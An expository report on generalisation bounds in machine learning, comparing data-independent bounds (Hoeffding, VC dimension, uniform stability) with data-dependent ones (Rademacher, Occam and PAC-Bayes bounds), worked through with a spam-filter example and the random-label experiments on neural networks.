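# Data-dependent and data-independent generalisation bounds: certifying a learner's error before or after seeing the training sample

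## What a generalisation bound says and what is needed to compute it

A generalisation bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on a learned predictor's error on examples outside its training data. Machine learning needs such theorems because nobody can observe the error rate on future data. Training error can be measured, but learning algorithms are very good at making it small whether or not they have learned anything. Statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 and by Leslie Valiant in 1984, studies when training error is a fair guide to error on future data. Some of its bounds can be computed before any data are collected, while others require the sample and often the trained predictor.

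### The quantities involved

For a spam filter, the *sample* is n emails, each with its correct label. We assume that these emails and the ones the filter meets later are drawn independently from the same unknown *distribution*. A *predictor* is any rule that turns an email into a label. A *loss* scores a single prediction, here 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The *true error* of a predictor, also called its risk or population loss, is its average loss on fresh examples from the distribution. Its *training error*, or empirical risk, is its average loss on the sample. The *generalisation gap* is the true error minus the training error. These definitions are standard, and *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023) gives similar ones. If spammers change their habits next month, the assumption of a single distribution fails, and none of the theorems below covers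 next month's mail.

No useful bound can hold for every possible sample, since all n emails might happen to come from the same colleague. A bound therefore comes with a *confidence parameter* δ, the maximum probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound is false. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) describes δ as the probability that the bound fails because of an "unusual" training set. A typical bound has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the gap is at most ε".

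### One predictor, fixed in advance

Suppose someone writes the filter's rule before looking at any of the sample, say "spam if the subject line contains the word *prize*". The training error of that rule is an average of n independent numbers, each 0 or 1, whose expected value is the true error. All that remains is to ask how far such an average can stray from its expectation, and Wassily Hoeffding answered that in 1963. The one-sided form in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, specialised to losses between 0 and 1, becomes

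P(true error − training error ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is √(ln 20 / 20,000), about 0.012. If the rule gets 8% of the sample wrong, its true error is at most about 9.2%, unless the sample is among the 5% or fewer for which the bound fails. Four times as many emails would halve the margin to 0.006. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the margin only to 0.026. A two-sided version, which also limits how far the true error can lie below the training error, replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and gives 0.014.

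The calculation used neither facts about email nor the complexity of the rule. A network with a billion weights would get the same 0.012, provided its weights did not depend on the sample. This is why testing on held-out data works.

### Why this fails for a learned predictor

Suppose now that a learner uses the sample to choose the rule. It stores every email with its label, returns the stored label for any of those emails, and answers "not spam" to everything else. If the labels are fair coin flips and no email ever recurs, the training error is 0 and the true error is one half. The gap is therefore 0.5 on every sample, about forty times the figure from Hoeffding's inequality, which seemed to allow a gap larger than that figure on only 5% of samples.

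The inequality is still correct. For any one table of 10,000 answers written in advance, the chance that 10,000 coin flips all match it is 2 to the power −10,000. The memorising learner matches every flip because it writes its table after seeing them.

Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes the fallacy in general terms. Every predictor has its own set of bad samples, on which its training error is misleadingly low. Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of that set at δ but does not identify the samples in it. The inequality therefore does not rule out a learner that maps every sample to a predictor for which that sample is bad, as the memorising learner does.

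Real learners come close to this. Nagarajan recounts an experiment that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, in which they gave every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, a random label. A neural network trained in the ordinary way still reached zero training error, but it did no better than guessing on new images. The same network, trained with the same algorithm on the correct labels, generalised well.

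The classical repair is to change the order of the statement. Hoeffding's inequality has the form "for each predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is small". A learner needs a stronger property, called uniform convergence, which has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is small for all predictors in the class at once". Here the *hypothesis class* is the set of predictors from which the learner may choose. If uniform convergence holds, the guarantee applies however the learner made its choice. It requires a larger ε, and much of learning theory is about how to calculate how much larger, and from what information. Another route is to prove something about the particular learning algorithm, for example that deleting one training example barely changes its output.

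### Data-independent and data-dependent bounds

The rest of this report relies on a distinction that Hellström and Durisi (2020) make in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*. They call a bound that holds with a stated probability *data-independent* if it does not depend on the specific sample drawn, and *data-dependent* if it does. The value of a data-dependent bound is therefore random, and a different sample of 10,000 emails would have produced a different number.

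Data-independent bounds can be used to calculate a *sample complexity*, the number of examples that guarantees a chosen accuracy at a chosen confidence, and so to plan data collection. Data-dependent bounds are often tighter, and many data-independent bounds are relaxed versions of them.

The random-label experiment helps explain why. If a bound holds for every distribution and its value depends only on the sample size, the network and the training algorithm, then its value is the same whether the photographs have correct or random labels. With random labels, the gap between test and training error was about 0.9, because the training error was zero and the network could do no better than guess among ten categories on new photographs. The bound must therefore be at least about 0.9 in both cases, even though the network trained on correct labels generalised well. Getting a smaller bound for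 that network requires making the bound depend on the data or assuming something about the distribution.

Freund (2000), in *Self bounding learning algorithms*, made the same complaint about what he called a-priori bounds. One can calculate their probability of failure before observing the sample and without any assumption about the distribution, which is why they are usually far too pessimistic. His example is a program that grows a decision tree by repeatedly choosing the split that looks best. An a-priori bound has to allow for every tree the program might have grown. But if one split looks much better than the others on the data at every step, a different sample would almost certainly have led to the same tree, and the bound should allow for only that tree.

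Relaxation in the other direction, from data-dependent to data-independent, can make a bound much looser. Hellström and Durisi discuss a case from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a randomised predictor by how far the learner's final weighting over predictors has moved from a weighting fixed beforehand. The original data-dependent bound grows with ln(1/δ). A relaxation by Raef Bassily and colleagues replaces the amount of movement on the actual sample with its average over samples, which worsens the dependence on δ to 1/δ. At δ = 0.001 the first factor is about 7 and the second is 1,000. The dependence worsens because, when only the average of a non-negative quantity is known, the best general guarantee is that the quantity exceeds 1/δ times that average with probability at most δ.

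### A known gap is not a known error

A data-independent bound fixes only the limit on the gap in advance. The limit on the true error is that number plus the training error, which is unknown until the sample has been collected and the predictor trained. Suppose a team knows in January that its gap will be at most 0.05. If the filter it trains in June has a training error of 0.03, the certificate, which is the resulting limit on that filter's true error, is 0.08. If the training error is 0.40, the certificate is 0.45, which gives little assurance even though the limit on the gap still holds.

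Valle-Pérez and Louis distinguish gap bounds from error bounds, and explain why distribution-free theory can give a gap bound before the sample is seen but not an error bound. By the No Free Lunch theorem, no learner can guarantee a small true error without assumptions about the distribution. If the labels are coin flips, for example, no filter has a true error below one half. The gap can still be small, because a learner restricted to simple rules will do about as badly on coin-flip labels in the sample as outside it.

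The distinction disappears if one assumes that the learner can always fit the sample perfectly. Training error is then zero, so a bound on the gap is also a bound on the error. This "realisable" case gives an error guarantee before any data arrive, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about the data instead of an observed training error.

### Four kinds of input

The most practical way to sort bounds is by what one has to feed into them.

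| Input, besides sample size and δ | Example | When its value is available |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis class | VC dimension | Before any data |
| The observed sample | Rademacher complexity on that sample | After collection, before training |
| The learned predictor | Norm of its weights, its description length | After training |
| The unknown distribution | Mutual information, average Rademacher complexity | Never exactly |

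The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It depends only on the class, so a bound that uses it needs no data. Other bounds need no data because they use a property of the algorithm. To use uniform stability, for instance, one proves that removing any one example from any sample changes the loss on any example, including the removed one, by at most β. The resulting bound shrinks as β does. For the memorising learner, removing an email can change the answer to that email from right to wrong, so β is 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it allows any error rate.

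Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the examples. Hellström and colleagues give a bound that uses its value on the actual sample, and note that a similar bound holds with its expected value over all samples. The formulas look almost the same, but the bounds belong in different rows of the table because computing the first requires only the sample, while computing the second requires the distribution.

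For the learned predictor, Nagarajan gives the example of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two categories with a flat boundary. Ignoring constants, its gap is at most about √(‖w‖²/n), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector learned in training. The number of weights does not appear in the bound and could be infinite.

Authors do not fully agree on how to classify bounds that assign a penalty to each predictor. Valle-Pérez and Louis call some of them "data-independent" because the penalty formula may be fixed before any data arrive, but they also point out that dependence on the data enters automatically once a learning algorithm picks the predictor. We treat such bounds as data-dependent because one cannot compute the penalty without knowing the predictor.

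### Data-independent, and still not computable

The last row of the table causes the most confusion. The standard example is the bound of Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. They treat a learner as a noisy channel, with the sample S going in and the predictor W coming out. The mutual information I(S;W) measures how much the output reveals about the input. Formally, it is the relative entropy (a standard measure of discrepancy) between the actual joint distribution of S and W and the one they would have if W were independent of S. For losses between 0 and 1 their theorem becomes

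|average gap| ≤ √(I(S;W) / 2n),

where the average is over samples and over any randomness in the learner.

The result is appealing because it measures how much the predictor depends on the sample, which was the problem with the memorising learner. If W were independent of S, the predictor would be as good as fixed in advance, and the information and the average gap would both be zero. The more the predictor depends on the sample, the larger the gap can be. Unlike the VC dimension, the information depends on the distribution, the class and the algorithm together.

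Computing the mutual information bound requires knowing how often the learner would output each predictor across all possible samples, which depends on the unknown data distribution. The bound is data-independent by Hellström and Durisi's definition because its value is the same for every sample, but that value generally cannot be computed before or after seeing the sample. The bound is useless when the data and the predictor's parameters are continuous and the learner is deterministic, a common case in which Hellström and colleagues note that the mutual information is infinite.

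Data-independent bounds do not always yield a usable sample complexity. Xu and Raginsky derive a formula for the required sample size, but the mutual information is one of its inputs, so the formula helps only where something known caps the information. If the learner chooses among k predictors, the information is at most ln k. For 1,000 candidate filters and 10,000 emails, the average gap is then at most √(ln 1,000 / 20,000), about 0.019. The Gibbs algorithm, which picks a predictor at random with probability proportional to a preset weight times exp(−b × training error), also has a cap. Its information is at most 2b whatever the distribution. With b = 100 and the same 10,000 emails, the average gap is at most 0.1, and a sharper analysis that Xu and Raginsky cite lowers this limit to 0.005. In both cases, the cap moves the bound from the last row of the table to the first.

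Otherwise, one can replace the unknown overall distribution of W with any fixed distribution Q and accept a looser bound. Xu and Raginsky's algebra shows that the information term then grows by exactly the relative entropy between the true distribution of W and Q, so a good guess at Q loosens the bound only a little. For the sample in hand, the discrepancy between the learner's output distribution and Q involves nothing unknown, and it is essentially the quantity that PAC-Bayes bounds use.

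Freund found another way to obtain a computable bound for his decision trees. His first theorem counts the outputs that the learner could plausibly produce under the true distribution, so computing the count requires knowing that distribution. He then lets each statistic that the learner consults vary over a range around its observed value, wide enough to cover the plausible range around the true value. This larger count includes every output in the original one, so it is safe to use, and it can be computed from the sample alone. In general, though, the computation may take exponentially more time and memory than the learning itself.

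Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, conclude from the problem with mutual information that the most useful bounds must be computable, and therefore must depend on the sample. They seem right about computability, but a computable bound need not depend on the sample, since a VC bound can be computed without one.

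## Bounds that are known before any data are collected

Hoeffding's inequality covers one predictor fixed in advance, but a learner chooses among many. The simplest way to cover them all is to apply the inequality to every predictor the learner might choose and add up the failure probabilities.

### Finite classes

Take a spam filter with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The learner marks some of the words as suspicious, and the filter calls an email spam if it contains at least one marked word. Each word is either marked or unmarked, so the hypothesis class H contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ filters.

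For any one of these blacklists, the probability that the gap reaches ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Writing |H| for the number of predictors in the class, we get

P(some predictor in H has a gap ≥ ε) ≤ |H| exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H has a gap of at most

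ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is uniform convergence, so the bound holds however the learner picks its blacklist. Here ln|H| is about 693, and for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the bound is √(696 / 20,000), or about 0.187, compared with 0.012 for a single filter. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.188.

Solving for n instead gives the sample complexity:

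n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε².

A gap of 0.05 for the blacklist class needs about 139,000 emails.

The learner needs far fewer emails if some blacklist classifies every email correctly and the learner always finds one that fits the sample. A filter with true error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−nε). The same union bound then limits the true error to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, which is about 0.070 for 10,000 emails. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires only about 13,900 emails. These smaller numbers depend on the assumption that a perfect blacklist exists, which nobody can check before collecting the data.

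### What one can do with the number in advance

A team that pays ten cents per labelled email can calculate that it needs about $13,900 to guarantee a gap of 0.05. It can also find out before spending anything that the bound cannot guarantee this gap with the data available. If only 10,000 labelled emails will ever be available, ln|H| can be at most 2nε² − ln(1/δ), which is about 47, so the class may contain no more than about 2⁶⁷ filters. The team would have to cut its vocabulary from 1,000 words to 67, accept a larger gap, or look for a different kind of guarantee.

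A supplier can also write the number into a contract, promising a gap of at most 0.05 at 95% confidence before anyone has labelled an email. The figure does not depend on which sample is later collected. Engineers who use scenario optimisation, a method of designing against randomly sampled conditions, have an advance bound for the same purposes.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The union bound is loose because it adds failure probabilities as if no two filters ever failed on the same sample. Two blacklists that differ in one rare word make nearly the same mistakes, so they fail on nearly the same samples. For an infinite class, the sum is infinite and the bound is useless, even if the class is very simple.

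Suppose a filter gives each email a numerical score and calls it spam when the score is at least t. There are infinitely many thresholds t, but they produce only n + 1 different labellings of n emails with different scores, because moving t between two neighbouring scores changes no label. Vapnik and Chervonenkis built their theory on counting labellings instead of predictors.

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definitions. The *growth function* Π(m) is the largest number of different labellings that the class produces on any m points. The class *shatters* a set of m points if it produces all 2ᵐ labellings of them. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

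Thresholds shatter one email, since t can lie on either side of its score. They cannot shatter two, because no threshold calls the lower-scoring email spam and the higher-scoring one not spam. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. If each email has two scores and a filter draws a straight line through the plane, with spam on one side, the VC dimension is 3. Three points that do not lie on a line can be split in every way. Four points cannot, because no line separates two opposite corners of a convex quadrilateral from the other two, and no line separates a point inside a triangle from all three corners. The blacklists have VC dimension 1,000. If 1,000 emails each contain a different single word from the vocabulary, a blacklist can produce any labelling of them by marking the right words.

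Counting labellings of the sample is not quite enough, since the true error also depends on emails outside it. The proof gets around this by imagining a second sample of n emails. If a predictor's training error is far below its true error, its error on the second sample will probably be well above its training error too. Now only 2n emails matter. The class behaves in at most Π(2n) different ways on them, and the union bound needs to run over only those. The version that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971 gives

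gap ≤ √(8(ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ)) / n)

for all predictors at once. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is about 0.107 for thresholds and 0.139 for straight lines. Both classes are infinite, yet both figures are below the 0.187 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ blacklists.

If the VC dimension is d, a combinatorial lemma usually credited to Norbert Sauer shows that Π(m) is at most (em/d)ᵈ whenever m is at least d. So ln Π(2n) grows at most in proportion to d ln n, and because the bound divides it by n, the bound goes to zero as n grows. If the class shatters sets of every size, ln Π(2n) equals 2n ln 2, and the bound stays above 3 however many emails one collects.

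Later proofs removed the factor ln n. In the form that Valle-Pérez and Louis give, the gap is at most

C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for some constant C. Apart from constants, d has taken the place of ln|H|. The sample complexity is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², and an upper limit on d is enough to fix the number of examples in advance, as *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (2008) notes. With infinite d, no number of examples is enough for every distribution and every target.

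As in the finite case, a perfect fit improves the rate from 1/√n to roughly 1/n. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) uses a version with explicit constants, (2/n)(d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)). This bound puts the true error of any straight line that fits all 10,000 emails below 0.01.

The VC dimension d can differ from the number of adjustable parameters, although the two are equal for thresholds and straight lines. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* points out that some classes with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension. The usual example labels a number by the sign of a sine wave with adjustable frequency, since a fast enough wave can be made to fit any labelling of suitably placed points.

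### The worst distribution and the ordinary ones

Most of the 0.187 for blacklists is not slack in the proof. Suppose every email contains exactly one vocabulary word, all 1,000 words are equally common, and a fair coin decides whether each email is spam. A sample of 10,000 then has about ten emails per word. A learner that blacklists a word when most of its emails in the sample are spam gets a training error of about 0.38, because ten coin flips rarely split evenly. Its true error is 0.5, so the gap is about 0.12. A bound that holds for every distribution must hold for this one, so it cannot be below about 0.12 for this class and sample size.

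The same kind of argument works when a perfect blacklist exists. Suppose one word accounts for 90% of emails, and each of the other 999 appears in one email out of 10,000. A sample of 10,000 emails misses any given rare word with probability about 37%. The learner can only guess whether to mark the words it missed, and if coin flips decided the true blacklist, half of those guesses are wrong on average. Its expected error is therefore about 1.8%.

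Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) state the general result in *A Theory of Universal Learning*. Up to constant factors, the lowest expected error that any learner can guarantee across all distributions with a perfect predictor in the class is d/n, or a constant if d exceeds n.

On ordinary distributions, the error can be far below the worst-case guarantee, because the worst distribution changes with the sample size. If we keep the word frequencies above but collect 100,000 emails instead of 10,000, the chance of missing a given rare word drops to about 0.005%, and the expected error drops from 1.8% to about two in a million. The worst-case guarantee improves only tenfold, since it must now allow for a distribution whose rare words are ten times rarer. A learning curve plots error against sample size for one distribution, and Bousquet and colleagues point out that the classical theory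 captures only the upper envelope of these curves. In practice, people collect more data from the same source, so they move along a single curve.

They then study how fast a learner's error can fall on every fixed distribution for which the class contains a perfect predictor. For any nontrivial class, the optimal rate is exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Every finite class with at least three predictors can be learned at an exponential rate, but thresholds cannot, because for any learner there is a fixed distribution on which the error falls no faster than 1/n. Some classes with infinite VC dimension, for which no advance bound exists, can still be learned at an exponential rate.

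*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) shows how the data distribution affects the learning curve in a model with a fixed learner. If K items are equally common, the curve after D examples is exp(−D/K). If the frequencies follow a power law, with a few common items and many rare ones, the curve is also a power law. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments with a similar result for trained networks. The error falls as a power of the sample size, with an exponent that depends mainly on the dataset, whereas a VC bound has the same exponent for every dataset.

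These faster rates don't help us decide how much data to collect, because their constants depend on the distribution. For a finite class, the exponential rate depends on the smallest nonzero error of any predictor in the class, which is unknown before data are collected. Even if we know that most tasks are easier than the worst case, we may not know whether a particular task is.

### Using the algorithm instead of the class

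A bound can also be known in advance because of how the learner works. Uniform stability, the example given earlier, goes back to *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002). Its constant β limits how much the loss on any example can change when one training example is removed. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses a version in which the training example is replaced rather than removed, and the loss is averaged over the algorithm's randomness.

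The proof that stability limits the average gap is short and doesn't use the size of the class. If we swap a training example with a fresh one before training, the average loss on the fresh example after the swap equals the average loss on the training example before it, because both come from the same distribution. The swap replaces only one item in the sample, so it changes the loss on any example by at most β. The average loss on fresh examples is therefore within β of the average loss on training examples.

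Hardt and colleagues applied this to stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, which repeatedly picks an example and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the loss on it. They compare two runs on samples that differ in one example. A step picks the differing example with probability 1/n, and only then does it push the two runs apart by a fixed amount. On all other steps, if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth in the weights and the steps are small, the runs do not drift further apart. Adding up the steps gives

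β ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes),

where L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes over the data, β is at most 0.2. That figure does not depend on n, because more examples also mean more steps per pass. To benefit from more data, one has to shrink the steps or make fewer passes.

If the loss has curvature of at least some γ > 0, which adding a penalty on large weights can ensure, the bound becomes 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts. With L = 1, γ = 0.005 and n = 50,000, this is 0.008. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the distance between the runs can grow at every step. Hardt and colleagues still prove a bound for this case, but it requires step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the steps, and it grows with the length of training.

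These bounds limit the average gap over samples, but a contract would need a bound that holds with high probability. According to *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018), the 2002 result gives a high-probability bound of order (β + 1/n)√(n ln(1/δ)), which is of no use once β reaches about 1/√n. In the example with β = 0.008, it comes to about 3, ignoring constants. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) removed almost all of the extra factor of √n, so a small β now also gives a useful high-probability bound.

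Proving that β is small is the hard part. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, report that analytic limits on β give vacuous bounds even for small multi-layer networks, because they must cover every possible sample. They instead compute a region containing all the weights that training could reach if an example in the given sample were replaced. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound ones, but computing them requires the sample.

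### Neural networks

VC bounds are no better. For networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest possible VC dimension with W weights in L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. It therefore grows faster than the number of weights, and depth increases it further.

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) examines the VC bound for six networks trained to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and the training set had 55,000 images. The best known upper limits on their VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million. Even with the smallest of these limits and the constant C set to 1, the VC bound on the gap is about 22, and any bound above 1 is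 vacuous. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about ten billion images. The networks' actual test errors were between 1.3% and 1.8%.

Lowering the upper limits on VC dimension, which may be too high, would not make the bound useful. Dziugaite and Roy note that a network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights, and on these images a first layer of 72 units already has more weights than there are training examples. Once d exceeds n, the worst-case lower bound applies, and no sharper proof can give a useful guarantee for every distribution. The VC figure also moves in the wrong direction. Going from one hidden layer of 600 units to two of 1,200 raised it from 26 million to 187 million, while the test error fell from 1.8% to 1.5%.

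### The random-label experiment

These networks may still be simpler in practice than their VC dimension suggests. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used the random-label experiment described earlier to test how much standard networks can memorise. They trained networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with the same settings for true and random labels. The table gives the gap, test error minus training error, for networks trained without regularisation (techniques meant to discourage overfitting).

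| Network | Weights | Gap, true labels | Gap, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 0.49 | 0.89 |

Every network fitted more than 99% of the random labels, and training took only slightly longer than on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels without any tuning of the settings for the task.

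A bound computed only from the class, the algorithm and the sample size must be at least as large as the generalisation gap on random labels, even when the labels are true. For the small Inception network, this makes the bound over six times the actual gap on true labels. The same problem affects bounds based on VC dimension and uniform stability, because uniform stability also ignores the labels, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

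*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment rules out one possible defence of the classical account, that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. If that were so, the gap between training error and true error would be small on random labels too. True error on random labels is necessarily high, so training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero.

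Regularisation does not seem to supply the missing restriction either. With a penalty on large weights, the small AlexNet no longer converged on random labels, but the small Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them perfectly. When trained on true labels, the small Inception classified 86% of test images correctly without any regularisation and 89% with it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points, where d is now the number of input values per point. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the networks in the table had.

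They also gave random labels to only some of the images. The small Inception network fitted the training set perfectly every time, and its test error climbed steadily towards 0.9 as the share of random labels rose. A VC or uniform-stability bound would have had the same value throughout.

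## Charging only for the predictor that was learned

The finite-class bound divided the failure probability δ equally among all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ blacklists, but the union bound works just as well with unequal shares. Before the data arrive, we give each predictor h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow the bound for h to fail with probability δP(h). The total is still at most δ. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε now gives a different limit for each predictor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in the class has a gap of at most

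ε(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the weighted union bound. With equal weights of 1/|H|, it reduces to the finite-class bound. The limits hold for all predictors at once, and only the weight of the predictor the learner picks enters the certificate.

### Weights from description lengths

A common way to set the weights is to fix a code that describes every predictor as a string of bits. A predictor whose description is L bits long gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ. If no description is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. Since ln(1/P(h)) is then L ln 2, the limit becomes

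ε(h) = √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

People often call this an Occam bound, because it favours predictors with short descriptions.

Ten bits are enough to number any of the 1,000 words, so 100 bits can describe a blacklist with ten marked words. If a blacklist marks half the vocabulary, it is shorter to use one bit per word, marked or unmarked, which takes 1,000 bits. The length comes first so that the reader knows where the description ends. One standard code, Elias's gamma code, writes the number 100 as six zeros followed by its seven binary digits, which takes 13 bits. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits and takes 19 bits. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limits are as follows.

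| Filter | Description, in bits | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any blacklist, equal weights | 1,000 | 0.187 |
| Ten marked words | 100 + 13 | 0.064 |
| Fifty marked words | 500 + 17 | 0.134 |
| Half the vocabulary marked | 1,000 + 19 | 0.188 |

A learner that ends up with a ten-word blacklist gets a limit about a third of the old one. If it turns out to need the full 1,000 bits, the limit is 0.188, slightly higher than the 0.187 it would get with equal weights.

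Short descriptions can't improve the bound for most blacklists. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings have at most 100 bits, so any code can give descriptions that short to only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ filters. Choosing a code means guessing which filters the learner will find, and the bound is valid even if the guess is wrong. But the code must be chosen before anyone looks at the sample. Someone who designed it after training could give the learned filter a one-bit description and calculate a limit of 0.014 for it, even if the filter had memorised the sample.

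The team from the earlier example can therefore work out all the limits in January. It can promise its customer a gap of at most 0.188, but it won't know whether the lower limit of 0.064 applies until it has trained the filter in June. It can also use the limits to choose the filter. If the best ten-word blacklist gets 10% of the sample wrong and the best 500-word blacklist gets 2% wrong, their certificates are 0.164 and 0.208, so the shorter list has the better guarantee despite its higher training error.

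### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester began in the late 1990s, extends this from single predictors to weightings over predictors. The *prior* P is a weighting fixed in advance. After seeing the sample, the learner chooses a second weighting, the *posterior* Q, and classifies each new email with a predictor drawn at random from Q. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q does not have to follow from P by Bayes' rule. The true error and training error of Q are the averages of those errors over predictors drawn from Q.

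In place of ln(1/P(h)), the bound now contains the relative entropy of Q with respect to P, usually called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

If Q puts all its weight on one predictor, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)) again. Spreading the weight makes it smaller. Suppose hardly any emails contain any of the 900 rarest of the 1,000 words. The learner uses the data to decide which of the other 100 to mark, and marks the 900 by coin flips. Its posterior then gives equal weight to 2⁹⁰⁰ blacklists. If the prior gives equal weight to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰, then Q(h)/P(h) is 2¹⁰⁰ for every blacklist the posterior can produce, and the KL divergence is 100 ln 2, about 69. If the learner had settled on a single blacklist, the divergence would have been 1,000 ln 2, about 693, because the posterior would have fixed the choice for all 1,000 words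 instead of only the 100 decided from the data.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, give the two most widely used bounds in their modern form. Both use the quantity

K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

McAllester's bound, with constants that later authors improved, is

true error ≤ training error + √(K/2).

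In the coin-flip example, this puts the true error at most 0.062 above the training error. The extra term ln(2√n) is small, and it is needed for the bound to hold for every possible posterior at once.

The second bound goes back to John Langford and Matthias Seeger, and Andreas Maurer tightened it. It limits the distance between the training error p̂ and the true error p on a different scale:

kl(p̂‖p) ≤ K, where kl(p̂‖p) = p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)).

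The certificate is the largest p that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find easily. The inequality implies McAllester's form because kl(p̂‖p) is always at least 2(p − p̂)². For the ten-word blacklist, with 113 bits and 10,000 emails, K is about 0.0087, and the two bounds compare as follows.

| Training error | McAllester | Seeger–Langford–Maurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 0.009 |
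| 0.02 | 0.086 | 0.044 |
| 0.10 | 0.166 | 0.144 |
| 0.50 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

The difference comes from how much an average of zeros and ones can fluctuate. A filter with a true error of one half makes 5,000 mistakes on 10,000 emails, give or take about 50. A filter with a true error of 1% makes 100, give or take about 10. McAllester's form allows for the larger fluctuation at every error rate, while the other bound adjusts to the error rate in the sample. García-Pérez and colleagues show the same effect with an approximation in which the true error is at most p̂ + K + √(2p̂K). When p̂ is zero, only K remains, which for a fixed KL divergence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

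Unlike the 1/n rate for finite classes, this does not assume a perfect blacklist. The learner measures the training error on the sample, and the lower it is, the tighter the certificate.

The prior, or equivalently the code, must be fixed in advance, along with δ and the choice of bound. The posterior, its KL divergence from the prior and its training error all come from the sample. The prior may come from other data, including part of the sample set aside for the purpose.

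### The first useful numbers for neural networks

A neural network's weights are real numbers, and describing one exactly would take infinitely many bits. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by adding noise. If the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the posterior has mean μ and standard deviation σ, that weight contributes

ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / 2σ₀² − 1/2

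to the KL divergence. Take σ₀ = 0.1 and suppose training moves the weight by 0.1. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to about 0.001, the contribution is 4.6. If it tolerates noise of 0.1, the contribution is 0.5. A network can have far more weights than training examples and still get a useful bound, provided that most of its weights tolerate a lot of noise and stay close to where they started.

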